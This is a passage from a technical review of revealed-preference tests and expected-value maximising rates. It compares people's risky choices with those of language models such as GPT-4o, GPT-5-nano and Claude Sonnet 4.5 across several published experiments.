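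Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, makes only part of the spending random. If $w$ is the share of the budget that the subject actually spent on a good and $u$ is a random share, the simulated share is

$$(1-\lambda)\,w+\lambda\,u,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (the subject's own choices) to 1 (Bronars' random consumer). The analyst can then plot the power for every value of $\lambda$.

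On the two ticket budgets, a person might aim to spend 60 per cent of their tokens on the cheaper kind of ticket but spend 40 per cent of the tokens at random. The other 60 per cent of their spending follows the rule, so at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the tokens go on the cheaper kind. This person can never fail the test, because a contradiction requires spending less than a third on the cheaper kind both times. The power of 0.11 applies only if all of the spending is random.

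The formula also moves average spending shares towards an equal split. A person who spends 60, 30 and 10 per cent on three goods would average 47, 32 and 22 per cent if half the spending were random. Hjertstrand therefore offers a second version in which the random shares vary around the observed ones, keeping the averages at 60, 30 and 10. Neither version has a correct value of $\lambda$, and he leaves readers to judge how much randomness is reasonable.

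Another approach is to measure how close a person's choices came to a contradiction. Someone who spends half the tokens on each kind of ticket buys 30 heads and 15 tails on the first budget, and the reverse on the second. Each bundle would cost 75 tokens on the other budget, so both budgets would have to grow by 25 per cent before the choices conflicted. Andreoni and colleagues call a test demanding if growth of no more than 5 per cent would produce a violation. By that standard, 82 per cent of the subjects in the money-sharing experiment passed a demanding test or failed it only slightly, 2 per cent had serious violations, and for 16 per cent the test was too weak to be informative. For the risky prizes, the figures were 75, 15 and 10 per cent.

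When an experiment draws different budgets for each subject, the analyst can simulate random consumers on new budgets drawn by the same procedure or on the subject's own. Using new budgets measures the design's average power, while using the subject's own shows how informative that person's result is. The chance baseline for a maximising rate should likewise come from the menus the agent actually saw. With fifty budgets the two methods usually give nearly the same result, because almost all random consumers fail the test either way. With five or ten the results can differ, because one subject's budgets may hardly have crossed, and random consumers would then rarely fail.

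### Some utility function or expected utility

GARP allows any utility function that rises with the number of tickets, including one that values heads tickets for their own sake. Passing GARP therefore doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility.

An agent that spends all its tokens on heads tickets has a perfect efficiency index of 1. But on the second budget it pays 60 tokens for an even chance of 30 dollars, when tails tickets would have given it the same chance for 30 tokens. No one who maximises expected utility and knows the coin is fair would do that. The choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, and is higher for some amounts.

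An analyst can calculate an efficiency index for expected utility too, by shrinking the budgets until some expected-utility maximiser could have made the choices. For three simple rules on the two ticket budgets, the scores are:

| Rule | Index for any utility function | Index for expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on heads tickets | 1 | 0.50 |
| Spend half the tokens on each kind of ticket | 1 | 1 |
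| Buy equal numbers of both kinds | 1 | 1 |

The first rule is the budget version of always picking the first option, and it is the only one that the stricter index detects. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would spend half on each kind, and an extremely cautious one would buy equal numbers. But a person or a language model could follow either rule without taking risk into account. Adding more budgets with a fair coin wouldn't help detect this, because both rules get perfect scores on any number of them. Changing the coin's odds would reveal someone who kept splitting the tokens equally, since a maximiser with logarithmic utility would shift spending towards the more likely side.

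### Fifty budgets and 93 students

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a test of expected utility for budget data that doesn't assume a shape for the utility function. A budget line has infinitely many points, but they proved that the analyst needs to consider only the amounts the person actually chose, plus zero. If someone chose the bundles (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets, those amounts are the whole numbers from 0 to 6. The analyst looks for seven rising utility numbers, one for each amount, that make each chosen bundle at least as good as every affordable bundle built from these amounts, and strictly better than the ones that cost less. If such numbers exist, some utility function also explains the choices from the full budgets.

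They applied the test to an experiment that Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv published in 2007. Each of 93 Berkeley undergraduates divided 50 budgets between two assets, only one of which would pay. The two assets were equally likely to pay for 47 students, while the probabilities were one third and two thirds for the other 46. Only 16 students passed GARP exactly, and 2 passed the test for expected utility. Many more came close, as the table of pass rates shows.

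| Theory | Even odds, index 0.90 | Even odds, index 0.95 | Uneven odds, index 0.90 | Uneven odds, index 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 81% | 68% | 80% | 63% |
| Any that respects dominance | 64% | 49% | 72% | 57% |
| Rank-dependent utility | 64% | 49% | 72% | 52% |
| Expected utility | 64% | 38% | 39% | 26% |

Rank-dependent utility generalises expected utility by letting people give extra weight to the best or worst outcomes. When the odds are uneven, it explains the choices of far more students than expected utility does. At even odds and a threshold of 0.90, the two theories explain the choices of the same number. Overall, about half the students were within 10 per cent of expected utility, but fewer than a third were within 5 per cent.

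Uniform random consumers almost never passed any of these tests, even at 0.90, so power is close to 1 for every theory and predictive success almost equals the pass rate. Predictive success therefore ranks the most permissive theory, "any utility function", first simply because every student who satisfies a stricter theory also satisfies that one.

To compare the theories more usefully, Polisson and colleagues considered only the students and random data sets that passed GARP. Almost none of those random data sets satisfied expected utility, so the students' choices had much more structure than GARP alone requires. At a threshold of 0.90, the conditional predictive success of expected utility was 0.79 at even odds and 0.49 at uneven odds. For rank-dependent utility, it was 0.79 and 0.89.

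A stricter comparison starts from choices that respect dominance. At even odds and a threshold of 0.90, expected utility scores 0.87 and rank-dependent utility 0.75. Both theories explain all the students in this group, but the random data fit rank-dependent utility more often. At a threshold of 0.95 the order reverses, with expected utility scoring 0.78 and rank-dependent utility 0.99. The data don't clearly favour either theory, because their ranking depends on whether the analyst tolerates 5 or 10 per cent of waste.

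### Budgets with three assets

Using only two assets limits what such a test can detect. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave 168 students 50 budgets each to divide among three assets. Only one asset would pay, and all three had an equal chance of being chosen. They calculated three efficiency indices for every student.

| Theory | Students with an index above 0.95 |
|---|---|
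| Any utility function | 63.1% |
| Any that respects dominance | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

For 85 per cent of the students, the gap between a perfect score and their index for dominance was larger than the further drop to their index for expected utility. Nearly all theories that relax the independence axiom to explain the Allais paradox keep dominance, so they could improve on expected utility only slightly for these students.

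This doesn't mean that most of the students were nearly expected-utility maximisers, because a small further drop can follow a large initial one. It also doesn't show why they violated dominance. Someone who intends to maximise expected utility but misreads a price can buy too much of an expensive asset, which lowers the dominance index as well.

The third asset also lets the experiment test for longer cycles. With only two goods, any violation of GARP includes two choices that directly contradict each other. With three, a person could choose A over B, B over C and C over A without any two choices directly contradicting each other. Dembo and colleagues found no student whose only violations were these longer cycles. Theories in which people can rank any two options, but not always transitively, therefore couldn't fully explain the choices of any inconsistent student.

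Three assets make the test of expected utility more demanding. When simulated consumers chose at random but respected dominance perfectly, more than 80 per cent had an expected-utility index above 0.90 with two assets, compared with just over 20 per cent with three. The two-asset figure is much higher than the 13 per cent that Polisson and colleagues found at the same threshold, but their random data had to respect dominance only to within 10 per cent. Violations of dominance alone had probably brought many of those simulated consumers close to the threshold. Estimates of a test's power are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which conditions the random choices had to meet.

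### How stable the scores are

Efficiency indices fall as the number of budgets rises, because each new choice can add a worse contradiction but can't remove an old one. When Dembo and colleagues recalculated the indices on random halves of each student's data, the average index for dominance was 0.908 with 25 budgets, compared with 0.875 with all 50. Scores from 25-budget and 50-budget experiments therefore aren't comparable, even if the budgets come from the same procedure.

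The students' ranking hardly changed, however. The correlation between students' average scores on half the data and their scores on all of it was 0.97. This overstates how reliable the scores are, because each half is part of the full set and all the data came from a single session. The correlation suggests that the scores don't depend on a few unlucky budgets, but students would have to be tested again to find out whether they would score the same a month later.

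### Measuring distance from expected utility by prices

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to measure departures from expected utility. If the odds are even, a risk-averse maximiser who buys $h$ heads tickets and $t$ tails tickets at prices $p_h$ and $p_t$ chooses them so that

$$\frac{u'(h)}{u'(t)}=\frac{p_h}{p_t},$$

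where $u'$ is the utility of a little more money. Since this falls as the amount rises, the person should hold more of whichever ticket is cheaper. The theory is about how people respond to relative prices, and shrinking a budget leaves relative prices unchanged.

Their measure, $e$, is the smallest number for which changing relative prices by a factor of at most $1+e$ would make all the choices consistent with risk-averse expected utility. It is 0 for a perfect fit. Choice A in the earlier example has 25 tails tickets at 2 tokens each and 10 heads tickets at 1 token each. To explain that choice on its own, tails tickets would have to seem no more expensive than heads tickets, so the relative price must change by a factor of 2 and $e$ is 1. The same number can also measure mistaken beliefs about the odds or random shifts in utility.

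Echenique and colleagues calculated $e$ for 3,724 people in three large online surveys, who each divided 25 budgets between two equally likely outcomes. Only five people's choices fitted expected utility exactly. The median $e$ in the three surveys was between 2.1 and 2.7, so relative prices would have to change by a factor of more than three to reconcile the typical person's worst-fitting choices with the theory. People with a perfect index for GARP varied in $e$ about as much as everyone else, so consistency with some utility function was a poor guide to consistency with expected utility.

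The values also depend on the budgets. In one survey, 172 people had the same $e$, 3.59, because the largest adjustment for all of them came from the same budget line. Without that line, their scores would have been lower.

The real subjects were closer to expected utility than simulated people who chose uniformly at random. That was a low standard, because simulated people who chose at random while respecting dominance had substantially lower values of $e$ than the real subjects, who violated dominance on an average of six to nine of their 25 budgets.

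The two ways of measuring distance can give very different results for the same person. One participant put almost equal amounts in both accounts every time, but often put slightly more in the one with the higher price. This participant's efficiency index for expected utility was 1.000 to three decimal places, but $e$ was 4.39. Another participant violated dominance only once in 25 choices and had an $e$ of 0.62, but an efficiency index of 0.70.

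The efficiency index better measures how much mistakes cost, whereas $e$ is more sensitive to whether someone responds to prices in the right direction, however little money is at stake. For example, on the first budget, buying 19.8 heads tickets and 20.1 tails tickets wastes only half a per cent of the 60 tokens, since the reverse purchase would cost 59.7. Choice A wastes 25 per cent. Both choices have an $e$ of 1 because the agent bought more of the ticket that cost twice as much.

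## Published rates for people and language models

Studies of risky choice rarely report a maximising rate, but many give enough detail about the choice problems and people's responses for a reader to calculate one.

### People and models on the same lotteries

Choices13k is a data set of 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used the 9,831 problems in which people saw the probabilities and received feedback. They compared people's choices with expected value and asked five language models to predict what a person would choose. With two options per problem, the chance baseline is 0.50.

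For people, the reported mean squared error between their choices and those of an expected-value maximiser is 0.258, and the correlation is 0.4835. These figures are consistent with each other if each problem's answers were first reduced to the majority choice. The squared error would then be 1 when the majority chose the worse option and 0 otherwise, so the majority would have chosen the better option in 74.2 per cent of problems. When each option is better half the time, the correlation should be twice this rate minus 1, and 2 × 0.742 − 1 is 0.484.

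The share of individual choices that maximised expected value was probably lower, because many majorities are narrow. GPT-4o's predictions allow an estimate. When it reasoned step by step, they matched expected value in 97 per cent of problems, so they can stand in for it. Let $p$ be the share of people who chose the first option, with standard deviation $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between $p$ and GPT-4o's predictions. If both average one half, then

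$$\text{squared error}=s^2-rs+\tfrac14,\qquad \text{individual agreement}=\tfrac12+rs.$$

The reported error of 0.164 and correlation of 0.616 give an $s$ of either 0.21 or 0.40. The other models' figures imply a value close to 0.21, so people made the choice GPT-4o predicted about 63 per cent of the time. Since GPT-4o departed from expected value in fewer than 3 per cent of problems, people maximised expected value between about 60 and 66 per cent of the time.

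The models' rates are easier to calculate because each model gave one prediction per problem when it reasoned first. Subtracting the squared error from 1 gives the share of predictions that matched expected value, which was 0.78 for Llama 3 8B, 0.88 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B, and 0.97 for both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models overestimated how rationally people choose. GPT-4o predicted that people would take the option with the higher expected value in 97 per cent of problems, but the majority did so in 74 per cent.

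These figures are for the models' predictions of other people's choices. When GPT-4o instead reasoned and then chose as if it were the participant, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, which is a maximising rate of about 0.95 by the same conversion.

Reasoning made a large difference. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, only 64 per cent of its predictions matched expected value. Liu, Geng and colleagues fitted 18 behavioural models to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best description was a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo often weighed outcomes by their probabilities but in other cases treated all outcomes as equally likely. In problem 9 of the invented data set, option D gives a 10 per cent chance of 200 dollars and otherwise 5 dollars. An agent that treated these outcomes as equally likely would value D at 102.50 dollars and choose it, although it is the worst option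 on the menu.

People also overestimate one another's rationality. In a second task, people and models inferred a person's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Human judges may therefore find a model's account of human behaviour convincing even when its predictions are wrong.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

A person who chooses the option with the lower expected value may have misjudged the amounts or may dislike risk. Removing the risk helps to separate these explanations. A risk-free version of problem 1 would keep the gamble's layout, with half the tickets marked 100 dollars and half marked nothing, but would pay their average, 50 dollars, for certain. Anyone who wants more money should then prefer the 50 dollars to the 40, so choosing the 40 would be an error.

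*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, in which tasks of this kind ran alongside real lotteries. The fixed amount was always worth one unit more or less than the alternative, so there were no ties and the baseline was 0.50. In one experiment, people chose the more valuable option in 77 per cent of the risk-free tasks, and the rate was 87 per cent among those who first had to fill in a table of what each option would pay. In the main experiment, people who filled in the table first chose the more valuable option about 90 per cent of the time.

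Even with no risk, people missed the better option in up to 23 per cent of these tasks. The chance-corrected rate was 0.54 without the table and 0.74 with it. Filling in the table did not change the amounts on offer, so much of the difficulty must have been in working out what the options were.

The real lotteries are harder to score. People took the sure amount about three quarters of the time in the simpler problems, but that figure does not give their maximising rate. If the sure amount was better in half the problems, someone who took it 75 per cent of the time could have a maximising rate anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The rate would be 0.75 only if they took every sure amount that was better and half of those that were worse.

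One comparison does not depend on people's attitudes to risk. Some people saw the same lottery twice, once against the higher sure amount and once against the lower one. Nobody with stable preferences would take the lower amount but refuse the higher one. Someone choosing by coin flip would do this a quarter of the time, but people in the main experiment did it in only 5.7 per cent of 1,614 pairs. The test is easy to pass, since someone who always takes the sure amount can never fail it, but the result still rules out the idea that most of these choices were random.

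Some people miss the best option in risk-free tasks because they don't realise that the risk has gone, so subtracting the miss rate in these tasks from the miss rate in lotteries can give the wrong figure for misses caused by caution. In the experiment where the table raised the rate to 87 per cent, 27 per cent of the tables for risk-free tasks contained errors, and 58 per cent of those errors came from treating the task as risky. People who made that mistake took the fixed amount in 71 per cent of the simpler tasks, compared with 55 per cent for everyone else. Their errors looked like risk aversion because they were applying their usual caution to a task without risk.

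Researchers disagree about what such similarities mean. As Bernheim and colleagues recount, Oprea (2024) found that people deviate from expected value similarly in lotteries and risk-free tasks. He concluded that theories of risk preference designed to explain those deviations are probably a poor guide to what is good for people. Bernheim and colleagues found that the similarity weakened sharply once people understood that the risk-free tasks involved no risk, but people remained cautious in the real lotteries. This favours the view that much of the caution is a real preference. But they also found that comprehension checks miss a substantial share of objective errors in risk-free tasks, so someone who describes a lottery correctly may still choose badly by their own standards.

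In the risk-free tasks, more confident people were more likely to have chosen the better option, but in the lotteries, confidence was almost unrelated to maximising expected value. This would make sense if many people who turned down the higher expected value were doing what they wanted. The evidence is weak, though, since people often reported low confidence simply because they didn't know how the gamble would turn out.

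### One option or one attribute at a time

The way an experimenter displays a problem can also change the rate. Liu, Wei and Li (2021), in *Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice*, gave 45 students 60 choices between two single-prize gambles. In one session, a key press revealed the prize and probability of one gamble. In the other, it revealed both prizes or both probabilities. Every student did both sessions, at least three days apart.

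The odds of choosing the higher expected value were 1.32 times as high when students saw one option at a time as when they saw one attribute at a time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.52). The increase in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A rate of 60 per cent would rise to about 66 per cent, and a rate of 80 per cent to about 84 per cent. An odds ratio of 1.32 can't raise any rate by more than about 7 points, which is modest but comparable to the differences that many experiments look for.

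The students made the same choice in both sessions 78 per cent of the time, which puts a rough ceiling on how often they maximised expected utility. If a student's chance of maximising on a given problem was the same in both sessions and the two choices were independent, the average rate can't have been above 87 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced more agreement.

Liu, Wei and Li also report that 96 per cent of students followed an expected-value strategy when they saw one option at a time, and 87 per cent when they saw one attribute at a time. Students counted as following this strategy if a softmax rule based on expected value fitted their choices better than one based on the largest prize. The percentages are therefore not maximising rates, and a student who picked the better option 70 per cent of the time could still be counted.

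In their second experiment, which used an eye tracker, 50 people again made more choices in line with expected value when they saw one option at a time. The display seemed to work by changing the order in which people looked at the information. This time, the researchers selected 60 problems in which the option with the larger prize never had the higher expected value, so someone who always chose the larger prize would score 0.

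In that design, each option has one prize, so the option with the smaller prize can have the higher expected value only if its probability is higher. Always taking the more likely prize would therefore score 1.00 without any multiplication. An increase in the maximising rate on these problems could come from better weighing of prizes and probabilities or from more caution.

### Nine language models and 2,700 gambles each

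Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine language models to choose between a 50–50 gamble and a sure amount. In a third of the problems, the gamble was between a win and nothing, and the sure amount was a smaller win. In another third, the gamble was between a loss and nothing, and the sure amount was a smaller loss. In the rest, the gamble was between a win and a loss, and the sure amount was zero. Amounts ranged from 0.20 to 12 pounds. Each model made about 2,700 choices, over 30 runs of 90 problems with one problem per prompt.

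They report how often each model took the gamble when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to the sure amount. To turn these shares into maximising rates, we need the number of problems of each kind. The published table gives only the number of ties, 572 out of 2,700, but we can work out the other two counts from another table.

That table shows how often a purely expected-value model predicted each language model's choices. It predicted about 1,790 of GPT-4o-mini's 2,700 choices, or 66.3 per cent. In 572 of the problems the two options had the same expected value, and Marks and Vollberg counted the expected-value model as predicting the gamble. GPT-4o-mini gambled in 56.6 per cent of those problems, which accounts for 324 of the correct predictions. The other 1,466 came from the 2,128 problems that had a best option, so GPT-4o-mini's maximising rate is 1,466/2,128,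 or 0.69.

The figures for several models all imply that the gamble was better in about 1,310 problems and the sure amount in about 820. Much of the imbalance comes from the problems with both a possible win and a possible loss. The researchers set the win at between half and three times the loss, so about four in five of those gambles were favourable.

| Chooser | Took favourable gambles | Took unfavourable gambles | Maximising rate | Average of the rates on the two kinds |
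|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
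| *Always gamble* | 100% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| *Coin flip* | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GPT-5-nano failed to choose the option with the higher expected utility only two or three times in 2,128 problems, although the researchers had designed many of the problems to have close options. GPT-4o-mini scored 19 percentage points above a coin flip but only 7 above a rule of always gambling.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini took favourable gambles almost equally often, but Claude refused 89 per cent of unfavourable gambles while GPT-4o-mini refused 46 per cent. An experiment that offered only favourable gambles would not have shown this difference.

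### A leaning towards the gamble

GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by accepting gambles it should have refused. These accounted for about 440 of its 660 misses, although only 38 per cent of the problems were unfavourable gambles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly towards refusing, and about 70 per cent of its misses were favourable gambles that it turned down.

GPT-4o-mini's rate was low because it often failed to tell good gambles from bad ones. Its leaning towards gambling helped, because most of the gambles were favourable. Its choices have the same averages as those of an agent that finds the better option in 29 per cent of problems and otherwise chooses blindly, taking the gamble three times out of four. If that agent used a fair coin for its blind choices, it would be right in 65 per cent of both kinds of problem, and its overall rate would fall from 0.69 to 0.65.

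Llama 4 Maverick shows the opposite effect. Its maximising rate of 0.49 is slightly below the chance baseline, but it took the gamble only 28 per cent of the time, and an agent that gambled that often at random would score 0.45 on these problems. Llama 4 Maverick scored a little higher, so its choices had some connection with expected value, although its low rate of gambling hid most of that connection.

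A leaning may also depend on the type of problem. Marks and Vollberg separately asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel, from −50 to 50. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with the amount, and it rated winning 20 pence almost as highly as winning 12 pounds. It also rated wins more strongly than losses. An agent that maximised these ratings would always take a sure win over a chance of a larger one, and would always gamble in the other two types of problem. It would therefore gamble in two thirds of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini gambled in 68 per cent.

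The match could be a coincidence, because the published shares don't separate the three types of problem. Marks and Vollberg built a choice model from each language model's own ratings, with weights fitted to its choices. For GPT-4o-mini, this choice model predicted 73 per cent of the choices, compared with 66 per cent for expected value and 76 per cent for the best-fitting version of prospect theory. They warn against taking this fit as evidence that feelings drove the choices, since the language model had no access to its ratings when it chose. But some of what looks like random error when choices are scored by expected value may come from a fixed habit, such as always gambling to avoid a loss.

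### What ties do to the score

About 21 per cent of the problems were ties, such as a 50 per cent chance of 12 pounds against a sure 6 pounds. Like the tied menus discussed earlier, they provide no evidence of whether a chooser maximises, so the rates above leave them out. Including them can distort the comparison between models.

The predictive accuracy in Marks and Vollberg's table counts the gamble as the correct answer in every tie. They use it to compare choice models, not as a maximising rate, but it shows how much the scoring of ties can distort a rate. GPT-5-nano was almost perfect on the problems with a right answer, but its accuracy is only 0.82 because it took the sure amount in 86 per cent of ties. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in more than half of the ties, so its accuracy drops only from 0.69 on the problems with a right answer to 0.66 overall. The difference between the two models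 shrinks from 31 percentage points to 15.

Ties also affect conclusions about how the models choose. Some version of prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than expected value did. Marks and Vollberg point out that prospect theory fits better partly because it captures the preference for the sure amount in ties. For GPT-5-nano, the rule "take the higher expected value, and take the sure amount if they tie" predicts 97 per cent of choices, compared with 95 per cent for the fitted prospect theory model.

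### Same model, different prompt

When each prompt also contained the model's earlier ratings and choices, Kimi K2.5 took 74 per cent of favourable gambles and 26 per cent of unfavourable ones, so its rate of maximising expected utility, averaged over the two kinds of problem, fell from 0.92 to 0.74. When all the problems appeared in a single prompt, the average was 0.90. GPT-5-nano's average stayed above 0.98 in every version of the experiment.

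Kimi's results also depended on the topic. When the gambles became decisions about whether to buy a stock, with percentage gains and losses, and each decision had its own prompt, it chose the better option almost every time. Adding its earlier ratings to the prompts, without its earlier choices, lowered the average to 0.94. The ratings themselves or the longer prompts may have caused the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

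The nine models also differed in how much they could work out before answering. The prompt asked only for the chosen option, so GPT-4o-mini had to answer at once, while reasoning models such as GPT-5-nano could do the arithmetic first. Reasoning had a large effect on GPT-4o in the Choices13k problems, which suggests that this difference explains some of the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini. Ge and colleagues found a similar divide between reasoning and conversational models. A language model's maximising rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could reason first.

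Marks and Vollberg collected these choices in June 2026, so their table doesn't cover models released later. Foster's experiments, described earlier, included newer models but tested whether they could randomise, not how often they chose the better lottery.

### Choosing the right colour and the right bet

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the same instructions to people and to five language models. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes. Some boxes were red and the others blue, in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1. The player picked a colour and then decided how much to bet on it.

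For any given bet, the more common colour has the higher expected value. There are two colours and never five boxes of each, so ties don't arise and the baseline is 0.50. All five models chose the more common colour almost every time. The 120 people who did this task chose it less consistently, especially when the split was six to four. A wrong choice loses the least expected value at that split, so a softmax chooser would produce the same pattern.

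When the bet counts as part of the choice, its size also affects whether the choice maximises expected points. If a winning bet gains the amount staked and a losing bet loses it, the expected gain per point staked is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of boxes in the more common colour. This is always positive (0.2 at six to four and 0.8 at nine to one), so a player who maximises expected points should bet as much as possible every time.

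OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to maximising, betting around 90 per cent whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally bet over 60 per cent, GPT-4o under 50 and Gemini 1.5 Pro under 30. Gemini almost always picked the right colour, but its total score was lower than people's. Its maximising rate would be close to 1 if the analyst scored only the colour, and close to 0 if the size of the bet also had to be the best available.

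People bet cautiously when the colours were nearly balanced, staking for example 25 per cent of their points, and bet much more when one colour dominated. Those small bets did not maximise expected points. But a player with logarithmic utility who stakes a share of their current points should bet $2p-1$ of them, where $p$ is the probability of winning. That is 20 per cent when the colours are split six to four and 80 per cent when they are split nine to one. People's bets followed this pattern more closely than the models' bets did, because most of the models hardly responded to the odds. Calling the models' behaviour "near-optimal" therefore depends on taking points as the reference utility.

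In a second task, players drew cards from four decks and had to learn which were best. Two decks tied for the highest long-run return, so a random chooser would pick one of them half the time. All five models picked these decks more often than people did. By the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about evenly between the two good decks, while each model favoured one of them. A maximising rate would not show this difference, because choosing either good deck counts as a hit.

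### The figures side by side

| Study and chooser | Options | What defines the best option | Ties | Baseline | Maximising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Geng and colleagues: people, individual choices | 2 | Expected value | Not specified | 0.50 | About 0.63 (estimate) |
| The same: majority choice in each problem | 2 | Expected value | Not specified | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| The same: GPT-4o predicting people, after reasoning | 2 | Expected value | Not specified | 0.50 | 0.97 |
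| The same: GPT-4o predicting people, immediate answer | 2 | Expected value | Not specified | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Liu, Wei and Li: people | 2 | Expected value | Not specified | 0.50 | At most about 0.87 (estimate) |
| Bernheim and colleagues: people, risk-free tasks | 2 | The larger certain amount | None | 0.50 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Marks and Vollberg: nine language models | 2 | Expected value | Left out | 0.50 (always gamble: 0.62) | 0.49 to 0.999 |
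| Li and colleagues: five language models, colour only | 2 | Expected points | None | 0.50 | Close to 1 |
| The same: people, colour only | 2 | Expected points | None | 0.50 | Lower than the models |

The table leaves out the *Utility Engineering* score, which has no known baseline, and Helzner's rates, which describe simulated agents.

The rows are not directly comparable, even though they share a baseline of 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 on gambles with even odds and at most two possible outcomes, while people scored about 0.63 on the much more varied problems in Choices13k, so the difference in problems could explain part of the gap. People's rates on the lotteries (about 0.63) and the risk-free tasks (0.77) also came from different experiments, so the difference between them is not an estimate of how much caution lowers people's rate.

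People and models have been given the same problems only in Choices13k and in the tasks used by Li and colleagues. In both, the best-performing models were closer to expected value than people were. But conditions differed in Choices13k, where people answered each problem five times and received feedback, while the models had no such experience.

On Choices13k, GPT-4o's immediate predictions matched expected value 64 per cent of the time, about as often as people's own choices did. But the predictions and the choices largely departed from expected value on different problems. The correlation between the immediate predictions and the share of people choosing each option was 0.47, lower than the 0.62 for the predictions GPT-4o made after reasoning.
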